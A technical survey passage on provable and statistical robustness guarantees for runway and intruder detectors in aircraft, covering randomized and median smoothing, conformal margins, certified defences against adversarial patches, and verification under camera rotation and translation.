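Exhaustive proofs about runway bounding boxes have only covered images of up to 256 × 256 pixels, because a verifier has to follow the calculation through every layer of the network. Sampling methods run the network on many altered inputs and draw a statistical conclusion from the outputs alone, so the network can have any size or design. However, there is a small chance that the sample is misleading, and some of these methods take too long to run during an approach.

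### Randomized smoothing for a classifier

Randomized smoothing replaces a classifier $f$ with a smoothed classifier $g$, which returns the label that $f$ most often gives to noisy copies of the image:

$$g(x) = \arg\max_{c}\; \mathbb{P}\big(f(x+\eta) = c\big), \qquad \eta \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 I)$$

Here $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the noise on each pixel value. Suppose $f$ gives the most common label with probability at least $p_A$ and every other label with probability at most $p_B$. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter proved that no change with an ℓ2 size below

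$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\Big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\Big)$$

can alter the answer of $g$. The function $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations, so $\Phi^{-1}(0.933) = 1.5$. With two labels, the formula simplifies to $R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$.

The four-pixel toy detector classifies its image as "runway" because the total, 3, is above zero. Noise with a standard deviation of 1 grey level on each pixel gives the total a standard deviation of √4 = 2. Zero is then 1.5 standard deviations below the average total, so the detector still classifies 93.3% of the noisy copies as "runway". The certified radius is 1 × 1.5 = 1.5 grey levels, which matches the radius from the Lipschitz constant, as it always does for a linear classifier.

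The guarantee holds because changing the image only shifts the distribution of its noisy copies, and a wide distribution still overlaps heavily with the original after the shift. In the worst case, a change of size $\lVert\delta\rVert_2$ reduces the share of copies with the right label from $p_A$ to $\Phi(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \lVert\delta\rVert_2/\sigma)$. The label doesn't change as long as that share stays above a half.

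Nobody knows $p_A$ exactly for a real network, so the software estimates a lower limit from a finite number of copies. The table shows the best case, in which every copy gets the same label, for $\sigma = 0.25$ (64 grey levels) and 99.9% confidence.

| Noisy copies | Lower limit on $p_A$ | Certified ℓ2 radius | Same size spread over a 32 × 32 grey-scale image |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.933 | 0.38 | 3.0 grey levels |
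| 1,000 | 0.9931 | 0.62 | 4.9 grey levels |
| 10,000 | 0.99931 | 0.80 | 6.4 grey levels |
| 100,000 | 0.999931 | 0.95 | 7.6 grey levels |

A thousand times as many copies increases the radius only about 2.5 times.

In 2019, smoothing certified 37% of ImageNet images at a radius of 1, with a clean accuracy of 57%. LipNeXt's figures are well below these, at 22.4% and 41.0%, but it needs only one run per image, whereas Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter used 100,000 noisy copies and 110 seconds per image. Getting a label without a certificate took only 0.15 seconds with 100 copies, but the smoothed classifier then returned no label for 12% of images because the vote was too close. An attacker could exploit this by pushing the vote towards a tie.

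### Medians instead of averages for boxes

A box edge is a number, so there is no vote to count. The obvious substitute is to average the edge position over the noisy copies, but the resulting guarantee is almost useless. Suppose an edge can lie anywhere from 0 to 1,024 pixels and its average position is 512. With noise of 0.25 and a budget of 0.36, the guarantee for averages is

$$1024\,\Phi(-1.44) \approx 77 \quad\text{to}\quad 1024\,\Phi(1.44) \approx 947$$

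where 1.44 is the budget divided by the noise. This range stays the same even if every copy puts the edge within a pixel of 512, because the calculation uses only the average and the two extremes. It has to allow for an attack that makes a few copies produce wildly wrong positions and drags the average along.

Chiang, Kumar and colleagues introduced median smoothing in *Detection as Regression* to solve this problem. A few wild values barely move a median. For any change within a budget $\varepsilon$, the median of the altered image must lie between two percentiles of the original values:

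$$\underline{p} = \Phi\!\left(-\frac{\varepsilon}{\sigma}\right), \qquad \overline{p} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\varepsilon}{\sigma}\right)$$

For the same budget and noise, the 7.5th and 92.5th percentiles bound each edge. The software sorts the 2,000 values for each edge and, to allow for sampling error, takes roughly the 100th and the 1,900th. If those are 298 and 303 pixels, the edge cannot leave that range. The lowest IoU of any box within the four edge ranges is then the guaranteed IoU, as in the exhaustive proofs. Missing boxes count as infinite values, so the certificate fails if the detector misses the runway in more than about 5% of the copies.

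Scenes with several objects add a difficulty because the detector may list its boxes in a different order for each copy. Chiang and colleagues grouped boxes by label and by position in a 3 × 3 grid, then sorted them by location. They tested the method on 5,000 COCO images, using 2,000 copies of each.

| Detector | mAP@50, ordinary | mAP@50, smoothed | mAP@50, certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3 | 0.487 | 0.319 | 0.042 |
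| Mask R-CNN | 0.513 | 0.305 | 0.017 |
| Faster R-CNN | 0.505 | 0.299 | 0.015 |

These were the first certificates for a full object detector, but smoothing lowered the clean score by a third and certified very little. The true robustness may be much higher, since an attack within the budget reduced recall by only 1.1%, but that attack was fairly weak because it estimated each gradient from five noisy copies of the image. A runway image with a single object would avoid the sorting problem.

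Later work has mostly improved the parts around this method. *Certified PEFTSmoothing* (2024) fine-tunes an existing classifier to handle noise instead of training one from scratch. *Variational Randomized Smoothing for Sample-Wise Adversarial Robustness* (2024) chooses the noise level separately for each image and uses median smoothing to protect that choice from attack. *COMMIT* (2024) calculates guaranteed IoU for detectors that combine several sensors. For ordinary camera detectors, the 2020 method was still the smoothing baseline in a 2026 comparison, so it may have no clearly better replacement.

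### The delay in flight

If one run of the detector takes 10 ms, 2,000 runs take 20 seconds. An aircraft approaching at 70 m/s covers 1.4 km in that time and descends about 73 m on a 3° path. It would get four position updates between 6 km and the threshold. *Treatment of Statistical Estimation Problems in Randomized Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness* (2024) describes slow prediction and certification as the main weakness of smoothing in general. Lébé and colleagues consider median smoothing hard to use wherever detection has to be fast.

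Using fewer copies would save time, but at the 99.999% confidence level Chiang and colleagues used, a budget of 0.36 needs at least 148 copies, which take 1.5 seconds, or 104 m of flight. With only 148, the certificate has to use the most extreme values in the sample, so a single missed detection makes it fail. Halving the budget reduces the minimum to 43 copies, or 30 m of flight.

The copies are independent, so parallel hardware can process them together. But ten updates per second with 2,000 copies per update would require 20,000 runs per second, 200 times the throughput of a processor that takes 10 ms per run. The aircraft would have to power and cool a lot of extra equipment to reach that rate.

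Engineers could also compute the certificates on the ground for a set of test images. The aircraft would still have to run the smoothed detector, because the certificates do not apply to the original network. In flight, a few dozen noisy copies of each image might be enough to estimate the median, but the current image would not have a certificate.

A denoiser, a network that removes noise before detection, improves accuracy but adds to the delay because it must process every noisy copy of the image. It raised the smoothed YOLOv3's mAP@50 from 0.095 to 0.320 and its certified score from 0.004 to 0.042 without retraining the detector.

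### Resolution and small targets

The formula for the certified radius does not depend on the number of pixels. Changing every value by one grey level has a larger ℓ2 size in a larger image, but Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter point out that larger images also tolerate more noise. If an image's width and height double, four pixels cover what one did before, and averaging them halves the noise. The classifier can then tolerate twice the noise, so the certified radius doubles, as does the ℓ2 size of the change.

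This argument works for an object that fills the frame, but a distant runway has few pixels to average. On a 1024 × 1024 colour image, a radius of about 7 is needed to cover a change of one grey level in every colour value. At the ratio of budget to noise that Chiang and colleagues used, the noise would need a standard deviation of about 1,230 grey levels. A 3 km runway seen from 6 km covers roughly 85 pixels, or 255 colour values. Averaging over all of them would reduce the noise to about 77 grey levels, which is still more than the difference of 60 between runway and grass in the earlier fog example.

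The same limit applies to other ℓ2 methods. Replacing that runway with grass changes the image by only 3.8 in ℓ2 norm. A detector that is right both with and without the runway therefore cannot have a radius above 1.9 on both images. Smaller budgets can still be useful for small targets. A perturbation of size 0.36 confined to the distant runway would change each of its values by almost 6 grey levels. A bright printed patch can easily exceed all these radii, so it needs a different defence, such as masking parts of the image.

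At the 2020 noise level of 64 grey levels, an ideal detector could still find the runway, though it would struggle to locate the edges to within a pixel. It could not reliably distinguish a small intruder aircraft from the sky. Suppose the aircraft covers 4 × 4 pixels of a 2448 × 2048 colour image and is 20 grey levels darker than the sky. Averaging over the aircraft reduces the noise to about 9 grey levels, but the image contains over 300,000 patches of that size, and nearly 5,000 patches of empty sky would look at least as dark by chance.

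Cropping helps because changes outside the crop no longer matter. In a 128 × 128 crop, a change of one grey level to every value has an ℓ2 size of 0.87 instead of 7. The noise needed falls to about 154 grey levels, or 10 when averaged over the distant runway, so the runway is clearly visible. However, if another network chooses the crop, that network needs its own guarantee. A position estimate from other instruments could be used instead, if it is accurate enough. A longer lens puts more real pixels on the target, but enlarging the crop digitally does not help.

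All of this is calculation. No published study appears to have tested randomized or median smoothing on images of runways or airborne intruders.

### Probabilistic verification of full YOLO detectors

Liu and colleagues leave the detector unchanged and ask how often random noise makes it lose an object. Their method, presented at the ICLR machine learning conference in 2026, has three steps:

1. **Estimate the range of outputs.** The software runs the detector on 30,000 noisy copies and records how far each output number moves. It then runs 5,000 more copies and widens all the ranges by one common factor until every new output fits. If the worst overshoot is a confidence score that moved by 0.05 instead of 0.04, all the ranges grow by 25%.
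2. **Check non-maximum suppression.** An optimisation program looks for any combination of outputs within those ranges that would leave no acceptable box. If none exists, the object is safe.
3. **Check the failure found.** A failing combination may be one that the network never produces. The software uses 2,000 more copies to estimate how close real outputs come to it. If they stay well away, it removes that region from the ranges and repeats the second step.

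Fitting a single factor, instead of a separate one for every output, keeps the sample small. For each object, 37,000 noisy copies of the image are enough to establish with 98% confidence that the detector keeps the object in at least 98% of such copies. Applying a general sampling bound directly to all the boxes would take over 11 million copies.

Liu and colleagues tested eight YOLO networks, from YOLOv3 to YOLO11, on 100 COCO images with noise of up to 1 or 2 grey levels. They used a million further noisy copies per object to check which objects were actually robust. The method certified 85% to 97% of the robust objects, and 98.6% to 100% of its certificates were correct. The method's average running time ranged from 43 to 147 seconds on a server with eight graphics cards. It adds no delay in flight because the aircraft runs the ordinary detector.

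The 2% allowance is large for aviation. Durand and colleagues limited missed runways to one in 10,000 approaches. An allowance of one in 10,000 noisy versions would require more than 600,000 copies of each image for the second part of step 1 alone, by the formula given there.

The guarantee also covers only random noise. A deliberate change to the 1.2 million values of a 640 × 640 colour image could do around a thousand times as much damage as typical random noise of the same size, by the rough estimate used for the Airbus classifier. An attack could therefore make the network miss a certified object without contradicting the certificate. The certified IoU differed from the IoU under an actual attack by 0.42 to 0.53 on average, at an IoU threshold of 0.5. These are absolute differences, so they don't show how often the attack pushed the IoU below the certified value.

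Brückner and colleagues, who developed IoUCert, call these certificates unsound "even for small models" in their review of earlier work, but give no example there. The criticism is correct in the verifier's sense of "unsound", because random samples can miss a counterexample. Liu and colleagues also say that their guarantees are not deterministic. Certificates that failed more often than the stated confidence allows would be a more serious problem, but the tests with a million copies give no sign of that.

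Liu and colleagues calculate that randomized smoothing would need about 3.9 billion noisy copies of an image to certify a radius of 2 grey levels. This figure puts smoothing at a disadvantage because it assumes noise of only a third of a grey level. With noise of 2 grey levels, 23 copies would be enough for the same confidence, provided the network gave the same answer for all of them.

Their only runway result is on the small LARD network used in *VerifIoU*, where a version of the third step that uses proven bounds instead of samples raised the guaranteed IoU. No one has published a guarantee of this kind for a full YOLO detector on runway images.

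### Conformal margins around runway boxes

Conformal prediction uses a detector's past errors to calculate how much margin to add to its outputs. In *Robust Vision-Based Runway Detection through Conformal Prediction and Conformal mAP*, Zouzou, Andéol and colleagues (2025) applied it to two small YOLO detectors on LARD images, aiming to make the predicted box contain the whole runway.

The method compares predicted and true boxes on a separate set of calibration images. For each side, it records how far the runway extends beyond the predicted box. Zouzou and colleagues accepted a total error rate of 30%, split equally between the four sides, so each margin had to be large enough for 92.5% of the calibration images. If the left margin is 12 pixels, the system moves the left edge of every future box outwards by that amount. They also tried margins proportional to the size of the box.

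| Detector | mAP | mAP if the box must contain the whole runway | Runways fully inside the box | Average margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv5 | 0.969 | 0.008 | | |
| YOLOv5, fixed margins | 0.927 | 0.569 | 77.1% | 8.8 pixels |
| YOLOv5, proportional margins | 0.962 | 0.558 | 75.9% | 12.2 pixels |
| YOLOv6 | 0.981 | 0.013 | | |
| YOLOv6, fixed margins | 0.951 | 0.558 | 75.7% | 7.0 pixels |
| YOLOv6, proportional margins | 0.967 | 0.527 | 73.9% | 9.9 pixels |

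The ordinary detectors have almost perfect ordinary mAP, yet their boxes nearly always cut off part of the runway. Adding margins of about 10 pixels fixes this in three quarters of cases and takes almost no computation. Fixed margins probably lower the ordinary mAP more because they are large compared with the boxes of distant runways.

An error rate of 30% is far too high for landing, and lowering it takes more data. For a rate of one in 10,000, each side of the bounding box may fail only once in 40,000 images, so the method needs about 40,000 calibration images to set any finite margin. The original LARD dataset has fewer than 17,000 images.

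The guarantee is also an average over all images. The boxes could contain nearly every nearby runway, miss parts of most of the distant ones, and still meet the overall rate. The guarantee does not cover runways that the detector misses altogether, and it holds only if flight images resemble the calibration images. Fog or an attack would break that assumption. Zouzou and colleagues point to newer versions of the method that use Lipschitz-bounded networks to keep the guarantee under attacks of limited size.

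### Failure rates over a range of approaches

Durand and colleagues also estimated an average, but varied the approach instead of the pixels. They described each approach by its glide slope, usually close to 3°, and its distance from the runway, up to 4 nautical miles. A simulator produced an image for each chosen pair of values, and the detector either found the runway or missed it.

*Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems* (2023) describes the method used to choose the test points. After each test, the method updates a simple statistical model that predicts where the detector fails. It then picks the next point to explore untested areas, refine the boundary between success and failure, or examine the most likely failures. It estimates the overall failure rate from the model, weighting each region by how often aircraft fly there. For example, if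 one approach in 1,000 is unusually steep and the detector misses half of those, steep approaches add 0.0005 to the rate. Random testing would need thousands of images to include a few steep approaches, while this method can select them directly.

The efficiency comes from assuming that the detector behaves similarly at nearby points, so the method could miss a small region of failures between test points, such as one caused by an unusual shadow. The estimated failure rate of 0.58% after 33 tests has no confidence level, unlike the smoothing and conformal results. It also depends on how well the simulator imitates a real camera and on the assumed mix of approaches. *Bayesian Safety Validation* suggests flying a representative sample of the safe test points and comparing the detector's outputs with its outputs in simulation.

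## Guarantees against adversarial patches

Adversarial patches, which can change a small area of the image by any amount, need a guarantee of their own. With $m$ equal to 1 at pixels inside the patch and 0 elsewhere, the altered image is

$$x' = (1-m)\odot x + m \odot x''$$

where $x''$ is whatever the attacker prints and $\odot$ multiplies pixel by pixel. The budget limits the number, size, shape and position of the patches instead of a norm.

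A patch covering 1% of a 1024 × 1024 colour image contains about 31,000 values. Changing each by half its range would give a perturbation with an ℓ2 norm of about 89, compared with a budget of 0.36 in the median smoothing tests. An ℓ∞ budget large enough to turn a black pixel white would allow every possible image, including one with no runway.

*Adversarial Patch Camouflage against Aerial Detection* (2020) describes patches that hid parked aeroplanes from detection in overhead images, although the patches were small compared with the aeroplanes. Random noise patches of similar size had much less effect. A patch doesn't have to be on its target to work. In digital tests for *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection* (2026), patches lowered a detector's mAP from 0.562 to 0.060 when placed on vehicles and to 0.075 when placed off them. *Flying Adversarial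 Patches* (2023) describes mounting the pattern on another drone, which can carry it to any part of the camera's view.

### DetectorGuard

*DetectorGuard* (Xiang and Mittal, 2021) was the first published provable defence for object detectors against patches that hide objects. It runs an ordinary detector alongside a second network that only estimates where objects are. Each feature in the second network depends on a window of 33 × 33 pixels, so a patch affects only the features whose windows touch it. A 32 × 32 patch affects at most 8 × 8 of the 48 × 48 features computed from a 416 × 416 image, or less than 3%.

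The second network also sets negative evidence to zero, so a patch can at most erase the positive evidence in the features it reaches. To certify an object, the software erases those features for every possible patch position in turn and checks that enough evidence remains. In use, the system raises an alert if the second network finds an object that none of the detector's boxes covers.

The system is therefore guaranteed either to detect part of the object or to raise an alert. An alert is useful on approach if the crew has other instruments to fall back on, but false alerts could be frequent. With the YOLOR detector, DetectorGuard raised false alerts on 0.2% to 5.2% of clean images, depending on the dataset. At ten images per second, a rate of 0.2% would produce about one false alert a minute.

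### Certified masking in ObjectSeeker

Xiang, Valtchanov and colleagues (2022), in *ObjectSeeker*, removed the need for alerts and for a second network. Their system hides parts of the image and runs an ordinary detector on what remains:

1. Draw 30 evenly spaced vertical lines and 30 horizontal ones. Each line splits the image in two, and blacking out each side in turn gives 120 masked images.
2. Run the detector on the original image, which gives the "base boxes", and on every masked image, which gives the "masked boxes".
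3. Discard a masked box if more than 60% of its area lies inside a base box of the same class, because it is probably a duplicate.
4. Group similar masked boxes among those left, and merge each group into one box.
5. Return the base boxes and the merged boxes.

If a patch lies entirely on one side of a line, blacking out that side removes the patch, so the attacker can't influence the boxes found on the other side. The system doesn't need to know the patch's size, shape or position.

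The attacker could still use the patch to create a base box that makes step 3 discard a good masked box. The proof works because any such base box must overlap the object. Suppose the true box has an area of 400 square pixels. In a masked image without the patch, the detector finds a box of 300 square pixels, 60 of them outside the true box. For step 3 to discard this masked box, a base box must cover more than 180 of its 300 square pixels. At most 60 of those can lie outside the true box, so the base box must cover more than 120 square pixels of the true box, which is more than 30% of its area.

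For a true box $b$ and a masked box $b_m$, the general condition is

$$\frac{0.6\,|b_m| - |b_m \setminus b|}{|b|} > T$$

where $|\cdot|$ is area, $b_m \setminus b$ is the part of the masked box outside the true one, and $T$ is the share of the object that the final box must cover. Merging can only enlarge a box, so it never reduces this share. The software certifies an object if, for every allowed patch position, at least one patch-free masked image gives a box that meets the condition.

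### What the certificate covers

The main tests used $T = 0$, so the certificate guarantees only a box of the right class that overlaps the object. This guarantee is too weak for locating the runway corners, because a box around the entire image would satisfy it. Xiang and colleagues also built a version that certifies an IoU of 0.5, but only against patches well away from the object. It certified 48.3% of objects on PASCAL VOC and 37.8% on COCO.

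The certificate does not rule out false detections. A patch could make the detector report a runway that isn't there. Masking may increase this risk, since a false box from any of the 120 masked images can reach the final output. Xiang and Mittal suggest rechecking each reported box with a robust classifier, but this defence is empirical and has no proof.

To certify an image, engineers also need the true bounding box and a stated patch size, so they can only certify labelled test images. In flight, the system would run the five steps but could not determine whether the current image qualifies for a certificate.

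### Certified rates and running time

The table gives results for the YOLOR detector and one square patch covering 1% of the image. Certified recall is the share of all true objects that have a certificate. Xiang and colleagues measured it with the detector set to find 80% of objects on clean images, or 60% for COCO. "Far" means the patch is more than about a tenth of the image away from the object.

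| Dataset | Defence | Clean mAP@50 | Certified recall, patch far | Patch close | Patch on object |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VOC | None | 0.943 | | | |
| | DetectorGuard | 0.930 | 32.7% | 25.1% | 12.0% |
| | ObjectSeeker | 0.929 | 58.9% | 46.7% | 18.0% |
| COCO | None | 0.703 | | | |
| | DetectorGuard | 0.696 | 13.7% | 8.0% | 3.0% |
| | ObjectSeeker | 0.693 | 41.5% | 28.8% | 15.5% |
| KITTI | None | 0.932 | | | |
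| | DetectorGuard | 0.930 | 24.2% | 8.3% | 0.7% |
| | ObjectSeeker | 0.929 | 82.3% | 48.9% | 10.3% |

ObjectSeeker certifies more objects than DetectorGuard in every column, and unlike DetectorGuard's, its certificate also covers the class label. It lowers clean mAP@50 by about one point or less. On KITTI, its certified recall for far patches is higher than the 80% clean recall because a certified detection only has to touch the object, not reach the IoU of 0.5 that clean recall requires.

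The last column, for patches on the object, is the relevant one if an attacker can put the patch anywhere. Its values depend heavily on the overlap requirement. On VOC, certified recall for these patches is only 4.35% when averaged over different values of $T$. Larger patches, up to 10% of the image, lowered recall in this column further but barely changed the results for patches elsewhere.

The default settings need 121 detector runs per image. With a third as many lines, one graphics card took 771 ms per image at a size of 1,280 pixels, and eight cards took 117 ms. Shrinking the images to 640 pixels reduced this to 40 ms and lowered certified recall only from 58.8% to 58.4%, but at 320 pixels recall fell to 41.2%. Recall for distant runways and intruders would probably drop sooner, since they cover few pixels. DetectorGuard takes about 54 ms if its two networks run on separate cards, almost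 the same as its ordinary detector alone.

More recent progress has been on classifiers. *CrossCert* (2024) distinguishes certified recovery, which guarantees the right label despite a patch, from certified detection, which guarantees a warning. *CertMask* (Lyu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) improved certified accuracy by up to 13.4 percentage points over an earlier masking method by arranging masks to cover every possible patch position a set number of times. *Toward Patch Robustness Certification and Detection for Deep Learning Systems* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2025) extended certified detection to images that the classifier mislabels even without a patch. No certified object detector appears to have improved on ObjectSeeker.

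### Defences without proofs

*Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (2025) compares nine empirical defences, plus DetectorGuard and ObjectSeeker. The study generated 94 types of patch and tested the defences on pictures of people. The table shows average precision at an IoU of 0.5 for a YOLOv3 detector under one of the attacks. SAC and PAD locate the patch and remove it, while NutNet looks for regions that differ from normal image data.

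| Defence | One patch | Two patches | Three patches |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.322 | 0.298 | 0.271 |
| SAC | 0.619 | 0.585 | 0.573 |
| PAD | 0.866 | 0.802 | 0.813 |
| NutNet | 0.874 | 0.840 | 0.821 |
| DetectorGuard | 0.685 | 0.683 | |
| ObjectSeeker | 0.692 | 0.689 | |

The best empirical defences score well above the certified ones here, but the attacker designed these patches to fool only the detector. When the attacker knew the defence, SAC and LGS both failed easily. LGS smooths out areas of sharp pixel variation, so the attacker defeated it by making the patch smoother. PAD performed best, which the researchers attribute to its large segmentation model making gradients hard to compute. An attack that doesn't rely on gradients might still succeed. PAD also takes about 30 seconds per image, and in tests with printed patches it often mistook people for patches.

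No attack within the stated limits can succeed against a certified object, however much the attacker knows. Adaptive attacks could lower ObjectSeeker's score in the table but not its certified recall.

Several empirical defences also depend on the patches in their training data. Retraining SAC on the new collection raised its score against an unfamiliar patch design from 0.042 to 0.713, but retraining another defence, Ad-YOLO, raised its score only from 0.183 to 0.224. *IPG* (2025) describes a similar weakness in adversarial training on patches.

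*AdROD* (2026), a defence for self-driving cars, generates several sets of weights for one detector and looks for objects on which the resulting versions disagree. Attackers who knew about the defence tried to make the versions agree, but this conflicted with hiding the object and did not strengthen the attack. The result is encouraging, but the failure of these attacks does not guarantee that others will fail.

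### Runways and intruder aircraft

No published study appears to have tested a patch certificate on images of runways or airborne intruders. In their federated runway study, Li and colleagues list varying runway size, adversarial attacks and the computation required as challenges for runway detection. Certified masking addresses the attacks but adds computation, and it works worst on small objects.

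An aircraft with a 10 m wingspan spans about 0.31° at one nautical mile. A camera with 4,096 pixels across 60° has about 68 pixels per degree, so the aircraft is about 21 pixels wide. If the image is 2,048 pixels high, a square patch covering 1% of it is 290 pixels wide and could cover the aircraft. No method can certify an object that the patch may hide entirely. This limit already affects published results, since 47.2% of COCO objects are smaller than 1% of the image.

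A patch that large would have to be close to the camera, because at the intruder's distance it would be nearly 140 m across. A pattern painted on a 2 m square of the intruder would cover only about 4 × 4 pixels. But ObjectSeeker's default lines would be about 132 pixels apart horizontally and 66 vertically, so usually none would cross the aircraft. Every mask that removed the pattern would then remove the aircraft too. Closer lines would help only if the detector could recognise half an aircraft about 10 pixels wide.

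Masking is more promising if the patch is away from the intruder, for example on the ground or on a different drone. If a line separates the patch from the intruder, one masked image contains the whole intruder and none of the patch.

A runway at 6 km is as difficult as an intruder, but a nearer one is easier. From a height of 30 m and 280 m before the threshold, the LARD 2.0 sample camera would see a runway 45 m wide and 3 km long in a box of about 143 × 87 pixels. That is 1.2% of the image, so a 1% patch could cover about 70% of the box. But a 5 m square sheet at the threshold would look only about 16 pixels wide and 2 high, because the camera sees it at a shallow angle. Blacking out the image below the next line up would remove the sheet and leave more than half the height of the box. A detector might well find the runway in what remains, but the mask would also hide the two near corners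 that PnP needs. In the last moments before touchdown, the runway fills much more of the frame, so more of it should survive masking.

### Several patches, the lens and repeated frames

With two patches, the system has to combine masks in pairs, so 40 masks give up to 820 combinations. Xiang and colleagues tested this on 200 VOC images with two patches of 0.5% each. They certified 51.7% of objects when the patches were far from the object, 24.6% when they were close to it and 5.1% when they were on it. But they checked only one in 2,500 of the possible pairs of positions, so a complete check could give lower rates.

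A certificate for one patch does not cover two, and the number of combinations to check grows exponentially with the number of patches. *DisPatch* (2025) reports that ObjectSeeker's performance fell significantly on images with several patches. An attacker with access to an airfield could easily lay out more than one patch.

A mark on the lens or its protective window is too close to be in focus, so it darkens or blurs a wide area with no sharp edge. The certificate covers any pixel values inside the patch, including those produced by a partly transparent smear, but only if the patch area it assumes includes the whole blurred region. Glare from a scratch can spread across the entire image, which breaks the assumption that pixels outside the patch stay the same. A mark stays in the same place in the image while the scene moves, so comparing frames could help find it.

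A tracker can bridge a few missed detections, so an attack that succeeds in one frame may do little harm. *Safety Interventions against Adversarial Patches in an Open-Source Driver Assistance System* (2025) notes that only some patches cause wrong predictions that lead to unsafe driving. But failures in successive frames are not independent. A patch that hides the runway in one frame will probably hide it in the next, because the view has barely changed. Patches may also become more effective as the aircraft gets closer. In the 2025 comparison, average precision under attack by printed patches was about 60% at the shortest distance and 85% at 9 m.

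Xiang and colleagues suggest running ObjectSeeker on only some frames to save computation. Running it on every fifth frame would cut the extra work by 80%, but the system would then need a rule for cases where a runway is detected in a protected frame but not in the four unprotected frames that follow.

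## Guarantees over camera movement from explicit geometry

Turning a camera by half a degree changes almost every pixel in its image, but a single number describes the turn. A proof can therefore cover a range of angles or distances instead of a limit on pixel changes, if it includes the geometry that links the camera's position to the image. Researchers have used this geometry to certify a very small runway classifier and to prove properties of systems that represent the runway as simple lines. For a full landing chain, they have only searched for the worst camera angle.

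### A large pixel change from a small turn

The sample camera in LARD 2.0 has a focal length of 887 pixels, so a yaw of half a degree shifts the centre of the image by 887 × tan 0.5° ≈ 7.7 pixels. A runway 6 km away is 6.7 pixels wide, so it moves completely off its old pixels. If the runway is 60 grey levels brighter than the grass, as in the fog example, a noise budget that includes this turn must allow changes of at least 60 grey levels. Changes of 30 levels are enough to erase the runway, so no useful detector could be certified for such a budget, however well it handles turns.

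A yaw of up to half a degree varies only one number, the angle, so the images it can produce form a single curve in the space of possible images. Brightness shifts also vary only one number, and verifiers handled them far better than noise. Yaw is harder because it brings a different part of the scene into each pixel, whose value may rise and fall several times as the angle grows. Verifiers usually need straight-line bounds on each pixel value, so researchers have to derive those first.

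### From camera pose to pixel values

In *Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies* (2026), Durand, Gariel and colleagues derived such bounds for cameras looking at a flat surface, like a runway. The team works at the aircraft developer Joby Aviation and the verification company Safe Intelligence.

A homography is a 3 × 3 matrix that converts the position of a point in one picture of a flat surface into its position in another:

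$$H = K\left(R - \frac{1}{d}\,t\,n^{\top}\right)K^{-1}$$

Here $K$ contains the camera's focal length and image centre, $R$ and $t$ are its rotation and displacement between the pictures, $n$ is the direction perpendicular to the surface, and $d$ is the camera's distance from the surface. Multiplying $H$ by $(u, v, 1)$ gives three numbers. Dividing the first two by the third produces the effect of perspective and gives the new position.

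For a yaw of angle $\psi$, the formula simplifies. A pixel in column $u$ takes its value from column

$$u_0 = x_c + f \tan\!\Big(\psi + \arctan\frac{u - x_c}{f}\Big)$$

of the original picture, where $f$ is the focal length and $x_c$ is the centre column. With the LARD 2.0 camera, a yaw of 1° moves this source column by 15.5 pixels at the centre of the image and about 21 at the right-hand edge. The source position usually falls between pixels, so the software averages the nearest ones.

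The method assumes that the scene is flat, that nothing hides part of it as the camera moves, and that engineers know the lens well enough to correct its distortion. If the camera only turns, $t$ is zero and the formula no longer depends on the surface, so certificates for rotation do not need a flat scene.

A turn also brings scenery into the frame that the original picture does not contain. The software has to fill the gap, for example with black or a mirror image. Using a mirror image instead of black raised the share of CIFAR-10 images certified for yaw of up to 2.5° from 34% to 42%. Cropping the test image from a wider photograph would supply the real scenery.

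### Making the bounds sound

For each pixel, the software calculates one line that stays below the curve of pixel value against angle and another that stays above it. It finds the lower line as follows:

1. Calculate the pixel's value at several angles and fit a line just below those values.
2. Use the homography to limit how fast the gap between the curve and the line can change with the angle. This limit is a Lipschitz constant.
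3. Calculate how far the curve could dip below the line between the tested angles, and test more angles where the answer is too uncertain.
4. Lower the line by the largest possible dip.

Suppose the curve is 2 grey levels above the line at one angle and 1 above it at an angle 0.1° larger, and the gap can change by at most 50 grey levels per degree. Between the two angles, the gap is at least (2 + 1)/2 − (50 × 0.1)/2 = −1, so the curve could dip up to 1 grey level below the line. If the gap halfway between them is 1.2, the same calculation gives a lower bound of 0.35 for the first half and −0.15 for the second. Lowering the line by 0.15 therefore guarantees that the curve doesn't dip below it between the two angles.

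In *Verification of Geometric Robustness of Neural Networks via Piecewise Linear Approximation*, Batten, Zheng and colleagues (2024) developed this procedure for two-dimensional changes such as rotation and scaling. Durand and colleagues extended it to perspective and made it faster. For a 5° rotation of a CIFAR-10 image, their version took 99 seconds on average, compared with 910 for the earlier method. They also allowed each bound to bend once, so it follows a complicated curve more closely than a single straight line would.

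If the Lipschitz constant is too small, the software may not lower the line far enough, and a certificate could be false. In April 2026, the researchers corrected their code, which had left a term out of this constant.

### Results on a small runway classifier

Durand and colleagues passed the bounds to Venus, the verifier used on Boeing's classifier. They first tested published benchmark networks on 100 images each from MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, and CIFAR-10, changing one camera parameter at a time. The table shows the percentage of images certified. The distances in metres have little physical meaning for these images.

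| Camera movement | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Roll up to 5° | 61 | 69 |
| Pitch up to 5° | 5 | 10 |
| Yaw up to 5° | 25 | 7 |
| Forward up to 1 m | 50 | 21 |
| Sideways up to 1 m | 73 | 83 |
| Vertical up to 1 m | 53 | 24 |

The share of images certified is highest for roll and sideways movement, perhaps because these only rotate or slant the picture. Training often includes such changes, while pitch and yaw add perspective effects. The certified share also falls quickly as the angle grows. For yaw on MNIST, it was 76% at 1°, 25% at 5° and zero at 10°. A network for 30 × 30 pixel traffic signs had no certified images for any of the six movements.

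The runway classifier predicts whether a runway is visible, which could help a pilot decide whether to continue an approach. The researchers trained a small network on LARD images shrunk to 32 × 32 pixels. They labelled an image "visible" if the runway covered more than 25 pixels and "not visible" if it covered less than one, and excluded the rest. The network classified 594 of 656 test images (90.5%) correctly.

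Only 16% of the test images were certified for movements of 10 cm, and 1% for rotations of 1°. Training on images randomly rotated by up to 10° was not enough to make the network certifiable.

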